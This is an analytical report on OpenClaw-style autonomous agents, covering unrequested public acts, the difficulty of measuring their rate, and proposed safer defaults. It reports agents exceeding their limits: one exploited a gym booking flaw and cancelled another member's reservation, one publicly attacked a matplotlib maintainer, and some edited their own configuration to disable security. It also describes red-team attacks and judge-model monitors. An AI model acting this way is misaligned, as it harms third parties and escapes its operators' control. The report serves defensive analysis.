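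The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, classified the behavior as specification gaming, which means finding a shortcut that technically achieves an objective but conflicts with what the user intended (ASD, 2026). The matplotlib attack fits that description much less well, because insulting a maintainer did nothing to get the code accepted.

The always-on features also matter much less here. Bird was using the agent and had given it a task, so it didn't need a heartbeat or a combative persona. A check on outgoing email wouldn't have stopped it either, because the other gym member lost a place without the agent writing to anyone.

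### Rebuilding the gym

The security company Aikido then tested whether an agent would do the same thing. It built an imitation booking site with the same two weaknesses and connected it to Claude Opus 4.6 through an April version of OpenClaw. According to TechRepublic, the test included ten conversations, with a total of 1,130 messages and tool calls. The agent got past the booking limit in nine conversations, and in five of those it did so after the first user message. In two, it canceled another member's confirmed booking before stopping on its own.

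After one of these cancellations, the model wrote, "I shouldn't have tested that on a real reservation." It had evidently treated the booking as real, and it recognized the mistake only after the imaginary member had lost the place.

This makes Bird's story more believable, since the same model on the same software did something very similar when nobody had told it to exploit a flaw. It doesn't show how often an ordinary request would end this way. The Hacker News pointed out that all ten opening prompts told the model to examine the site's inner workings, and several mentioned the seven-day limit. Those prompts probably made the model more likely to exploit a flaw, and Aikido published no comparison in which a user simply asked for a class.

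The sample is also very small. Two cancellations in ten conversations give a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 56% for the true rate. Aikido also reported a figure of 96.38%, which is the average probability of the model's most common choice at 16 sampled decision points. This figure could easily mislead because it measures how consistently the model chose, not how often it caused harm.

Aikido ran Opus 4.6 with extended thinking turned off, and its researchers expected that more reasoning would lead to more refusals. OpenClaw had released 168 further versions by late August, and newer models have replaced Opus 4.6. Before releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic noted that it could be "overly agentic", sometimes taking risky actions without asking first.

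Aikido's Oliver Smith suggested that models' safeguards may react too strongly to explicit requests and too weakly to indirect ones. An episode at Northeastern fits this idea. The agent Jarvis refused to give a researcher the Social Security number in an email, but sent him the whole email, with the number included, when he asked for that instead. Jarvis ran on a different model, Kimi K2.5, so the weakness may not be specific to Claude. It is worrying in an agent with broad instructions, because most of what such an agent does follows only indirectly from what its operator wrote.

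### How much of Moltbook was human?

So many agents post on Moltbook that it should be the best place to count what they do in public, but it is hard to tell which posts came from agents acting on their own. Shambaugh cited an estimate that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity there. That figure seems to come from *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), which tries to separate autonomous accounts from human-prompted ones by the timing of their posts.

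An agent woken by a heartbeat should post at fairly even intervals, while an operator prompts an agent whenever they feel like it. For each account, the study divides the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap, which gives the coefficient of variation. If an agent posts every four hours on average, a coefficient of 0.3 means that the gaps typically differ from that average by about 72 minutes. The study interprets a value below 0.5 as a sign of an autonomous agent and a value above 1.0 as a sign of human prompting.

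A heartbeat gives an agent a chance to post but doesn't require it to. If an agent wakes at exact intervals and has the same independent chance q of posting each time, the coefficient is √(1 − q), so the agent has to post on more than three-quarters of its wake-ups to score below 0.5. An agent that posts only when it finds something worth saying will look much less regular, even if no person has intervened for weeks.

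Overnight breaks make the problem worse. Suppose Ines closes her laptop overnight, so her agent posts every hour only from nine in the morning until eight in the evening. Each day then has eleven gaps of one hour and one of thirteen. The average gap is two hours and the standard deviation is about 3.32, which gives a coefficient of variation of 1.66.

| What a fully automated agent does | Coefficient | What the timing suggests |
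|---|---|---|
| Posts at every wake-up | 0 | Autonomous |
| Posts at half of its wake-ups, at random | 0.71 | Neither |
| Posts at a tenth of its wake-ups, at random | 0.95 | Neither |
| Posts hourly by day and is off at night | 1.66 | Human-prompted |

These examples are calculated rather than observed, but data from Moltbook point to the same conclusion. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined the 100 most active accounts that were still running near the end of its data collection. By its measure, which covered comments as well as posts, 99 of them were irregular. Yet an account's median gap between actions was typically under four minutes, and one account had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds, which is faster than any person can type.

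A language model probably doesn't write that fast either. The busiest account was more likely running a script that posted prepared text in bulk, in which case it was automated but wasn't an agent choosing what to post. Anyone counting Moltbook activity therefore needs at least three categories: people, agents and ordinary spam programs.

*Autoreflection* accepts that very regular posting around the clock is strong evidence of automation. But it argues that irregular posting is only weak evidence of a person, because agents also wake when somebody mentions them, retry after a site limits their requests, and stop when their operators run out of credit. It cites three early accounts whose timing no human could plausibly have kept up. These accounts show that there was automation in Moltbook's first days, but not how common it was.

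*The Moltbook Illusion* compared its timing results with other signs of human influence, such as the content of posts and the profiles of the accounts' owners. It concluded that the content and timing signals were "genuinely orthogonal", or unrelated. That could mean people influence agents in two separate ways, by prompting them at odd hours and by shaping what they write. The result is still a problem for the timing method, because agreement between the signals would have been the best reason to trust it.

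On balance, the 54% estimate is too uncertain to rely on. Automated agents that post irregularly would raise it. Operators who dictate the text of scheduled posts would lower it, because the timing would look autonomous. The method also classifies accounts, so it doesn't directly measure the share of posts.

Even a perfect timing analysis couldn't count unprompted acts, because timing can help show what started a turn but not whether anyone requested the act. Most operators who connected an agent to Moltbook wanted it to post there, so an autonomous post on the site is usually a covered act.

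### Why incident reports don't give a rate

Suppose N agents run for n turns each, each turn has a probability p of including an unrequested public act, and a share r of those acts is reported. The expected number of reports is N × n × p × r. Journalists and people who maintain databases can count the reports, but N, n, p and r are all unknown. Ten reports could come from ten incidents if every one was reported, or from 100,000 if only one in 10,000 was.

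The number of agents is very uncertain. Shapira and colleagues mention 2.6 million agents registered on Moltbook in its first weeks, but registering takes only one turn, and an operator can abandon an agent the next day. Nobody publishes how many turns agents take.

People probably report only a small share of incidents, and they certainly report some kinds more than others. Someone has to notice the act, realize that an agent was responsible, and care enough to tell others. If the newsletter editor gets a wrong correction from Ines's agent, she will most likely delete it. An agent that insults a programmer with a popular blog will get far more attention. Successful actions are even less visible, because no database records cases such as a supplier getting a sensible reply at 2:30 a.m.

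News cycles also affect how common incidents appear to be. AI Incident Database's *Gym members* dates the gym incident to 30 April, so it took more than three months to reach the press. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) observed that it came out amid a run of more serious disclosures about AI agents. A chart of incidents by publication date would show many in August, including this one from April.

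Databases can't fill these gaps, because they draw on the same reports. OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026) records the gym case with a summary marked as AI-generated, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* records the same case, qualified with "reportedly". Such entries are useful for finding cases, but adding them together would count Bird's agent twice.

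Many reports also leave out what the operator had asked for. Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026) describes how Chris Boyd, a software engineer, gave his agent access to iMessage. Boyd said it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed random contacts. The agent may have acted without instruction, or a software fault may have sent the messages without the model choosing to. Steinberger, quoted in The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), responded that the software was "simply not done yet", which would fit either explanation.

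Even the people running agents can mistake hidden human prompting for autonomous behavior. Before the Northeastern team tested whether agents could get stuck in a loop, two of their agents seemed to have accidentally started replying to each other endlessly. The owner panicked and shut one of them down. It turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages to keep the conversation going. If experts watching their own server could make that mistake, a stranger looking at a GitHub account or a Moltbook profile is unlikely to do better.

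### Studies with a known denominator

A few projects do have a count of the chances an agent had to misbehave. Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to email an OpenClaw agent and try to make it reveal a secret. Willison (2026) reports that about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts and none succeeded. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate would be about 0.05%.

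People tried different tricks, and some were much better at it than others. The agent, which ran on Opus 4.6, also had explicit instructions never to reveal credentials or run commands in response to an email. Still, this is an actual count with a known denominator, and it is reassuring about one kind of attack. It doesn't measure how often an agent with ordinary instructions writes to someone without being asked.

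The Northeastern study can't show how common these failures are, and Shapira and colleagues didn't intend it to. They set out to show that failures were possible, which takes only one example, and they didn't record every failed attempt. Dividing their eleven main case studies by six agents or by two weeks therefore wouldn't give a meaningful rate.

The Moltbook experiment by Wilson and colleagues came closer to a suitable design, with roughly 5,200 sessions. But the agents' shared checklist required comments in every session, so their instructions already covered their public acts. Repeating the experiment without that requirement, and with working email accounts on a closed network, would give a useful rate of unrequested public acts for those agents.

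The team also restarted some sessions by hand after technical failures, sometimes changing how often they ran, so even the activity of agents scheduled to run every 20 minutes would have been somewhat irregular.

### What would give a rate

To measure how often real agents act in public without being asked, researchers would have to recruit operators before anything went wrong. For every turn, including uneventful ones, they would need to record what started it, every tool call that reached another person, the operator's messages, and the workspace files and skills as they stood at the time. Two people could then independently grade each outgoing act as requested, covered or uninstructed. Publishing their disagreements would show how often an instruction was too vague to determine the grade.

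The number of agents observed matters more than the number of turns for estimating how common uninstructed acts are. If turns were independent, about 30,000 without an uninstructed act would put the rate below one in 10,000. Twenty-one agents waking every half hour would produce that many turns in a month. But one agent's turns aren't independent, so those 21 agents might all be well behaved even if one in fifty agents elsewhere is not.

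Following a thousand agents for a month would give a much better estimate. If ten of them did something uninstructed in public, the estimate would be 1% of agents a month, with a 95% range of roughly 0.5% to 1.8%. It would apply to agents in general only if the thousand were representative, and people who volunteer to have their agents watched are probably more careful than average. Researchers would also have to report results by model and software version, because an average over a year of releases wouldn't describe any agent someone could install today.

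Part of this information already exists. When an agent uses a commercial model, the provider receives the full context of each call. With suitable privacy protections, a provider could in principle sample those calls and look for messages that nobody had requested. GitHub and email services have the posts and messages themselves, but no record of what led to them. Neither set of records would be complete for an agent like MJ Rathbun, which used models from several providers.

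## Safer default settings that have been proposed

A safer default is worth having if it prevents some harm and puts little burden on the operator, even when the incident rate is unknown. Defaults matter because many operators never change them. When Pirch and colleagues tested four agents, they used the recommended default settings wherever they could, since a typical user would do the same. They argue that security shouldn't depend on a user's expertise.

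### What governments advise

The most specific official advice comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Its *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (14 May 2026) calls OpenClaw's settings "permissive by default" and advises users to tighten them. It recommends several narrow agents instead of a single "all-powerful" one, a separate machine, and accounts that only the agent uses. It also advises having a person approve irreversible actions and messages sent on an organization's behalf. Software should enforce that approval where possible, because a model may bypass or "forget" a written prompt. IMDA also warns against leaving a powerful agent unsupervised for long periods, although people do run OpenClaw overnight.

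Many of these defaults protect the operator more than anyone else, as the matplotlib case showed. An enforced approval step might have helped Shambaugh, but IMDA's example of such a step involves a message from an organization, not a post on a hobbyist's blog.

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), cyber security agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK proposed stricter defaults. They want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person, and they want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. OpenClaw's template has since moved in the opposite direction on both points. By November, it had no general rule about asking when unsure, and it let the model judge whether the operator had requested an action. The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude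 handling most people's email.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has worked more on standards than on settings. It launched an initiative on AI agents on 17 February, six days after the attack on Shambaugh. The launch notice, *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*, lists three areas of work: industry-led standards, open protocols, and research on agent security and identity. Its planned guidelines will be voluntary, according to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). Two later posts, Fisher's *Back to the Future* (August 2026) and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (October 2026), also address identity. A good identity standard could let Gmail recognize which agent is connecting, but it wouldn't determine how often that agent should wake up or whom it may write to.

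The later *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), from NIST, NSA and CISA, comes closer to addressing unprompted acts. It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that breach its operator's limits. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the act, so an email caused by a prompt injection wouldn't count. The ten voluntary practices include shutting down the activity (the matplotlib operator left the agent running for six days), checking containment before restarting, and coordinating with affected parties. The three agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but say the practices may also apply to those who deploy them.

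Other governments have issued similar advice. IMDA's references include security guidance that China published in March for OpenClaw's users, cloud providers and developers. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that in August the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged sandboxing, oversight and tight access controls for agents.

### Schedules

The simplest safer default is to leave the heartbeat timer off until the operator gives it a task. Hermes Agent does this. According to Nous Research, a user starts a heartbeat by typing a command with an interval and an instruction. In the July version of OpenClaw, an operator could do much the same by setting the interval to `0m`. That setting would also keep HEARTBEAT.md out of the context of ordinary turns, so an old line about checking Moltbook would no longer reach the model automatically.

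With the default timer turned off, the agent won't notice anything its operator hasn't thought to ask about. No experiment has compared agents with and without a default timer, so the argument for turning it off is that the agent takes fewer turns.

Active hours reduce the number of heartbeats without turning the timer off, but OpenClaw leaves them unset by default. If Ines limited her agent's half-hourly heartbeats to between nine and six, it would have 18 a day instead of 48. Assuming the invented 1-in-1,000 chance per turn used earlier, and that turns are independent, the chance of an unrequested public act in a 30-day month would fall from 76% to 42%. With a heartbeat every two hours within the same active hours, or at most five a day, it would fall to about 14%. She would also be awake to notice the first bad email before the agent sent a second. But active hours apply only to heartbeats.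 The matplotlib agent used cron reminders, which would have kept running all night.

**Isolated sessions** have better evidence behind them. The MissClaw experiments showed that claims an agent reads during a heartbeat can affect its later answers in the same session. Starting a fresh session for each heartbeat blocks that route, although the agent can still save a claim to MEMORY.md. The agent also loses useful context, so it may ask the printer for the proofs an hour after Ines told it in chat that they had arrived. In OpenClaw, this setting is off by default. Hermes gives every cron job a fresh session, but its heartbeats deliberately share the conversation.

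Operators should be careful with `lightContext`, a related OpenClaw setting that removes every workspace file except HEARTBEAT.md from the heartbeat's starting context. The removed files include AGENTS.md and SOUL.md, which contain the written rules about asking before acting in public. OpenClaw recommends combining `lightContext` with isolation to save the most money, so an operator trying to cut costs could remove those rules from the turns that run unattended.

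Expiry dates would stop old routines from running forever. The five countries' agencies recommend explicit expiry timers when one agent delegates authority to another, and the same reasoning applies when an operator gives an agent a recurring task. OpenClaw's July heartbeat settings had no field for an end date. Hermes has a partial substitute, because resetting or leaving a chat on a messaging app clears its heartbeat. However, a useful job may expire without anyone noticing. Renewal notices would fix that, but people might soon approve them without reading them.

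### Persona and rule files

An operator could make SOUL.md and AGENTS.md read-only to the agent, or let the agent propose edits for approval. Official guidance supports both approaches, though it addresses permissions and security controls more than personas. The five countries' agencies would prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, and recommend checking active goals against an approved baseline. IMDA wants the kill switch, network rules and logging to run somewhere the agent can't alter them. A rule about public posts should have the same protection, at least if the operator relies on it.

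By default, OpenClaw lets the agent revise its persona, and its template encourages the agent to do so. NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs OpenClaw inside a locked-down container, protects the agent's configuration but not its memory. When Pirch and colleagues installed a skill with a script to overwrite the memory file, MEMORY.md, the script succeeded on NemoClaw, OpenClaw and the small agent Nanobot.

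The researchers also asked each agent to disable security measures by editing its own configuration file. OpenClaw and IronClaw did, but NemoClaw and Nanobot did not. This affects every OpenClaw setting discussed here, because a limit the agent can remove is only slightly better than a written request. When the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.5, OpenClaw didn't make the change but IronClaw still did, so the stronger model alone wasn't a reliable defense.

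The operating system has to protect the files, for example through a separate user account or a read-only folder in a container. Setting them to read-only inside OpenClaw isn't enough, because the agent can run commands. The agent must also lack administrator rights, or it could undo the protection.

Read-only files are practical, at least for short periods. In the Moltbook experiment, thirteen agents had no write access to SOUL.md for a week, and they kept posting. Read-only files do slow learning, because Ines would have to copy each new preference into the file herself. Requiring approval for edits avoids some of that work, though a written instruction to wait for approval can also block legitimate edits. Leaving MEMORY.md writable while locking the other two files seems a reasonable compromise, although Tallam's experiment suggests that memories alone can carry over much of an old persona's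 style.

### Skills

The agencies recommend an allowlist of approved tools and versions, with regular checks that they are still secure. IMDA similarly advises using only "trusted" skills, meaning those with readable source code, a known publisher or a verifiable record of how they were built. It also advises avoiding skills whose requested permissions go beyond their stated purpose.

Neither OpenClaw nor ClawHub uses an allowlist by default. Operators can create one with OpenClaw's install policy, but they have to write the rule themselves. The evidence for using an allowlist mostly concerns security flaws. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites a Cisco finding that 26% of about 31,000 public skills had at least one vulnerability. That is a good reason to install fewer skills, but it is little evidence of whether a skill without vulnerabilities will post too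 often. Moltbook's skill had a known publisher and readable text, so it might well have passed IMDA's test.

A ban on remote instructions would do more to limit unprompted posting than pinning a skill to one version. Pinning keeps the text on Ines's machine from changing, but a web page that the text tells the agent to follow can still change. In another test by Pirch and colleagues, a skill downloaded new code and immediately ran it on OpenClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. A pinned skill therefore also needs limits on which sites it can reach.

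Pinning a skill's version keeps its old bugs as well as its old instructions, and someone has to read each update before allowing it. This is manageable for three skills but probably not for thirty, which is another reason to have only a few.

### Accounts

IMDA and the five countries' agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task needs. For many operators, that would be permission to read and draft but not send. The service may not offer this option. Gmail, for example, combines drafting and sending in one scope. The agencies also suggest just-in-time credentials, which an agent receives only when it needs them for a high-impact action. These would at least separate permission to send email from permission to read it, but a person or system would still have to decide when to issue them.

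Rate limits are easier to add. IMDA recommends routing an agent's outgoing connections through a proxy, a program between the agent and the internet that can block destinations and cap the number of requests. A cap might have helped the engineer whose agent reportedly sent more than 500 messages, if iMessage traffic went through the proxy. It wouldn't have helped Shambaugh, because the attack took only one blog post and a link. A low cap would also interrupt ordinary work, since checking an inbox can take many requests. Counting emails and posts instead of requests would be better, but the proxy would have to recognize them in each service's traffic.

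**A disclosed identity** would be more useful to strangers. IMDA recommends dedicated accounts, and the five agencies want each agent to have its own cryptographic keys. These measures help a company work out which of its agents did something, but a newsletter editor bothered by an agent still wouldn't know whom to write to.

The missing default is a line on the agent's profile and at the end of its emails, identifying it as an agent and giving a contact address for its operator. The operator wouldn't need to publish a home address or even a real name, as long as someone read the messages sent to the contact address. The address might attract spam and abuse, and the default depends on operators being honest. Still, with a contact address, Shambaugh could have asked the matplotlib agent's operator on the first day to stop it.

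The last proposal is a single switch that revokes all of the agent's access. IMDA recommends a kill switch outside the agent's reach. Stopping OpenClaw's gateway ends the agent's turns but leaves its tokens valid, so the operator has to revoke access separately at Google, GitHub and X. A proxy that supplies all the credentials could come close, because shutting it down would cut off every service at once. But it wouldn't cover a browser where the operator had logged in by hand, and a fault in the proxy would interrupt useful work. Any switch also depends on the operator being willing to use it.

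### Limits that don't depend on the model

Researchers have tried several ways to enforce limits even when the model makes a bad choice. Pirch and colleagues compare an agent to an operating system, where the model is an untrusted user, its tools are the operations it can request, and the software around it should decide which requests to allow, as a kernel does. They tried 16 attacks on four agents, using an open-weight Qwen model, and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

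| Agent | Attacks that applied | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | 16 | 16 |
| NemoClaw | 16 | 11 |
| IronClaw | 12 | 7 |
| Nanobot, with its sandbox on | 15 | 7 |

In the most relevant attack, which was also one of the simplest, someone with access to the agent's chat asked it to message a third person, and all four agents did so. When the researchers switched to GPT-5.5, OpenClaw no longer complied, but IronClaw still did. The attacks show that nothing in the default software stopped an agent from writing to strangers, though they were deliberate and so don't show how often an agent does this by itself. The researchers suggest filtering which accounts an agent can contact, much as a firewall filters websites.

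*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (Ge, 2026) proposes a layered system that combines a sandbox, a second model that acts as a judge, restricted tokens for communication between agents, and a log that nobody can rewrite. Before a risky tool call, the judge receives the task and the proposed call, and returns "allow" or "block". OpenClaw's code from early March had an optional sandbox and logs the agent could alter, but no equivalent of the judge or the tokens.

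Ge tested the judges on 1,081 artificial tool calls in Chinese, with an English translation. A single local model, Qwen2.5-14B, caught about 98% of the calls that followed injected instructions or poisoned documents, but it also wrongly blocked 10% of harmless calls in Chinese and 20% in English. Using two models in sequence, with GPT-4o-mini second, reduced false alarms to between 2% and 7% while catching about 92% of those attacks. Malicious skills were harder to detect. All four layers together added about one second per call, nearly all of it from the judge.

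Even the lowest false-alarm rate would be a nuisance if bad calls were rare. The best two-model result caught 91.9% of bad calls and wrongly flagged 1.9% of good ones. If 10 of an agent's 1,000 tool calls were outside its task, judges with those rates would block about nine bad calls and 19 good ones, so about two out of three blocks would be mistakes.

The judge also needs a task to compare the call with. If the task is "Read the project's configuration file", a call that sends the file to a stranger's website clearly doesn't fit. But a heartbeat may give the judge only the same vague instruction it gives the agent, such as "check for anything urgent". Ge's figures therefore probably overstate how well the judge would handle Ines's overnight email.

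Other designs check actions with fixed rules instead of a second model. *ClawLess* (2026) intercepts system calls, the requests programs make to an operating system to open files or connect to a network, and checks them against a formal policy. *Tether* (2026) infers larger actions from those calls and applies rules that can depend on earlier actions. On two sets of coding tasks, counting only runs whose actions it could model, it had 100% recall and raised false alarms in 2.3% to 5.0% of runs. It doesn't yet track action counts or rate limits, which the paper lists as possible extensions.

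*SecureClaw* (2026) puts the final check in a separate program that verifies each request again. It also gives the model reference numbers in place of protected data. The policy engine in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) can block a `git push` until security scans have covered every recent edit. Adding the engine to an existing defense raised the average run time from 5.9 seconds to 7.7 seconds with one policy and 10.2 seconds with another.

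Fixed rules work well for enforcing an order of events or blocking a destination, but much less well when the problem is what a message contains. The attack on Shambaugh went out through `git push`, and a scan for bugs and leaked passwords would presumably have passed it. Whether such tightly limited agents can stay useful at scale is a research question, according to *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026).

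### How other products schedule work

Several products have narrower defaults for scheduled work than OpenClaw does. The table compares OpenClaw and Hermes as of November with OpenAI's coding agent Codex as of May and Claude Tag as of July. Claude Tag, an Anthropic product then in public beta, lets a team give Claude work in a shared chat channel.

| Product | Who creates the schedule | What a scheduled run may publish |
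|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | The software creates one at setup, and the operator or agent can add more | Whatever its tools and logins allow |
| Hermes heartbeat | The user, by command | Replies to its own chat, plus whatever that session's tools allow |
| Codex automation | The user, Codex when asked, or a skill | Findings to a private inbox, with wider access depending on the sandbox |
| Claude Tag routine | People in the channel | Posts to that channel, plus whatever its connections allow |

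Hermes is less restrictive than it looks, because its heartbeat keeps the session's full set of tools and the instruction not to invent work is only text in the prompt. It does change the default, since the heartbeat runs only if someone asks for it. Approval requests also stay visible in the chat, even when there is nothing else to report.

Codex relies more on its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Automations*, scheduled runs never ask for approval if the organization's policy allows that. In the two narrower sandbox modes, a tool call that needs network access fails unless the user has added a rule allowing that command. With full access, Codex can use the network without asking. The "never ask" setting is therefore fairly safe only in a narrow sandbox. A skill can also create an automation, so the user may not have written every schedule.

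Claude Tag is designed to publish, but mainly to people who can change or stop what it posts. Anthropic's *Set up routines* explains that anyone in the channel can list, edit or disable its routines. No setting in OpenClaw lets a GitHub maintainer turn off an agent's posts in this way. Claude Tag's protection doesn't extend to people outside the channel. A routine has the same permissions as a typed request, so if the channel's GitHub connection can comment on a project, presumably the routine can too. Routines also continue after their creator leaves the organization, although they stop if someone removes the creator from the channel.

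Codex and Claude Tag do narrower jobs than a personal agent, so OpenClaw couldn't copy all of their defaults. But it could copy the private inbox and the rule that a person has to ask for the first schedule.

### The case for permissive defaults

Many people install these agents because they want an assistant that takes initiative. An agent that waits for precise orders would have little advantage over a chatbot. Steinberger was pleased when an agent asked after his health. IMDA accepts that a personal assistant needs autonomy and broad access to be helpful. The benefits also come every day, while harmful public acts may be rare. Even with very loose settings, the Northeastern agents mostly waited for detailed instructions.

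Strict defaults can also backfire. An operator who runs into a dozen restrictions in the first hour may turn them all off, leaving less protection than a moderate default would have given. Pirch and colleagues warn that people tend to grant too much access when permission requests become tiresome. Operators can also change any setting, so those who want a cautious agent can already have one.

Restrictive defaults are easier to justify than permissive ones, because an enthusiast who wants an agent to post freely will find the setting, but a beginner doesn't know which risks to look for. IMDA similarly says that users should accept these risks deliberately, not because they never looked at the defaults. The operator also gets most of the benefit from a permissive setting, while strangers bear part of the harm without having agreed to it.

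The case for letting an agent act unasked is strong when it reads, sorts, researches or drafts, because its operator can ignore a bad result. The case is much weaker for emails to new people and public posts. A sensible default could therefore allow the first kind of work and require the operator to turn on publishing separately. The five countries' agencies recommend widening an agent's autonomy in stages, as people learn how it behaves. This takes patience, but an operator can get useful drafts from the first day.

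### An example configuration

Suppose Ines wants help with the shop's email and with its website, whose code is in a private repository belonging to the shop's GitHub organization. Following IMDA's advice, she creates two narrow agents. Every setting in this block comes from OpenClaw's July documentation, though the values are hers:

```json5
{
  agents: {
    list: [
      {
        id: "mail",
        default: true,
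        heartbeat: {
          every: "2h",
          activeHours: { start: "09:00", end: "18:00" },
          isolatedSession: true,
          lightContext: false,
          target: "telegram",
          to: "INES_CHAT_ID",
          ackMaxChars: 0,
          prompt: "List urgent new email and draft replies here. Do not send anything.",
        },
      },
      { id: "github" },
    ],
  },
}
```

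Once any agent in the list has its own heartbeat block, OpenClaw runs heartbeats only for agents that have one, so the GitHub agent, which has none, doesn't get a heartbeat. Naming Ines's Telegram chat keeps reports out of whichever group she used last. Setting `ackMaxChars` to zero should deliver any text that accompanies the "nothing to report" marker, so a short admission won't be dropped. She should also delete HEARTBEAT.md, since an empty one would make OpenClaw skip the run. The late November version has retired heartbeats, so there she would create an ordinary automation with the same instructions and delete the built-in "Proactive check".

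The other limits come partly from OpenClaw and partly from elsewhere:

| Limit | Ines's choice | What provides it |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Allow listed reading commands and ask about the rest | OpenClaw |
| Messaging and browser tools | Ban both | OpenClaw |
| Skills that can post | `disable-model-invocation: true` | OpenClaw |
| New skills | Refuse every installation | OpenClaw's install policy and a short script |
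| Email access | `gmail.readonly` | Google |
| Code access | A fine-grained token for one repository, expiring in 90 days | GitHub |
| SOUL.md, AGENTS.md and the configuration | Read-only to the agents | The operating system or a container |
| Outgoing traffic | Approved sites only, with an hourly cap and an off switch | A separate proxy |
| Identity | "Run by Ines" and a contact address | The GitHub agent's profile |

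The mail agent can't send the 2:30 a.m. reply, because it is off at that hour and its Google login doesn't permit sending. Ines has to copy its drafts into Gmail herself. If that becomes too tedious, the first change should be to let the agent send replies to people she already writes to, using a small script that checks her address book. The GitHub agent can prepare code, but she sees a prompt before each push.

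IMDA recommends testing limits by attempting what they forbid. Ines could ask the agents to email the newsletter's editor, edit AGENTS.md and open an issue in a public repository. Her token might not block the issue, since GitHub users report that even a read-only token can open issues in public repositories. In that case, only the command prompt would stop it.
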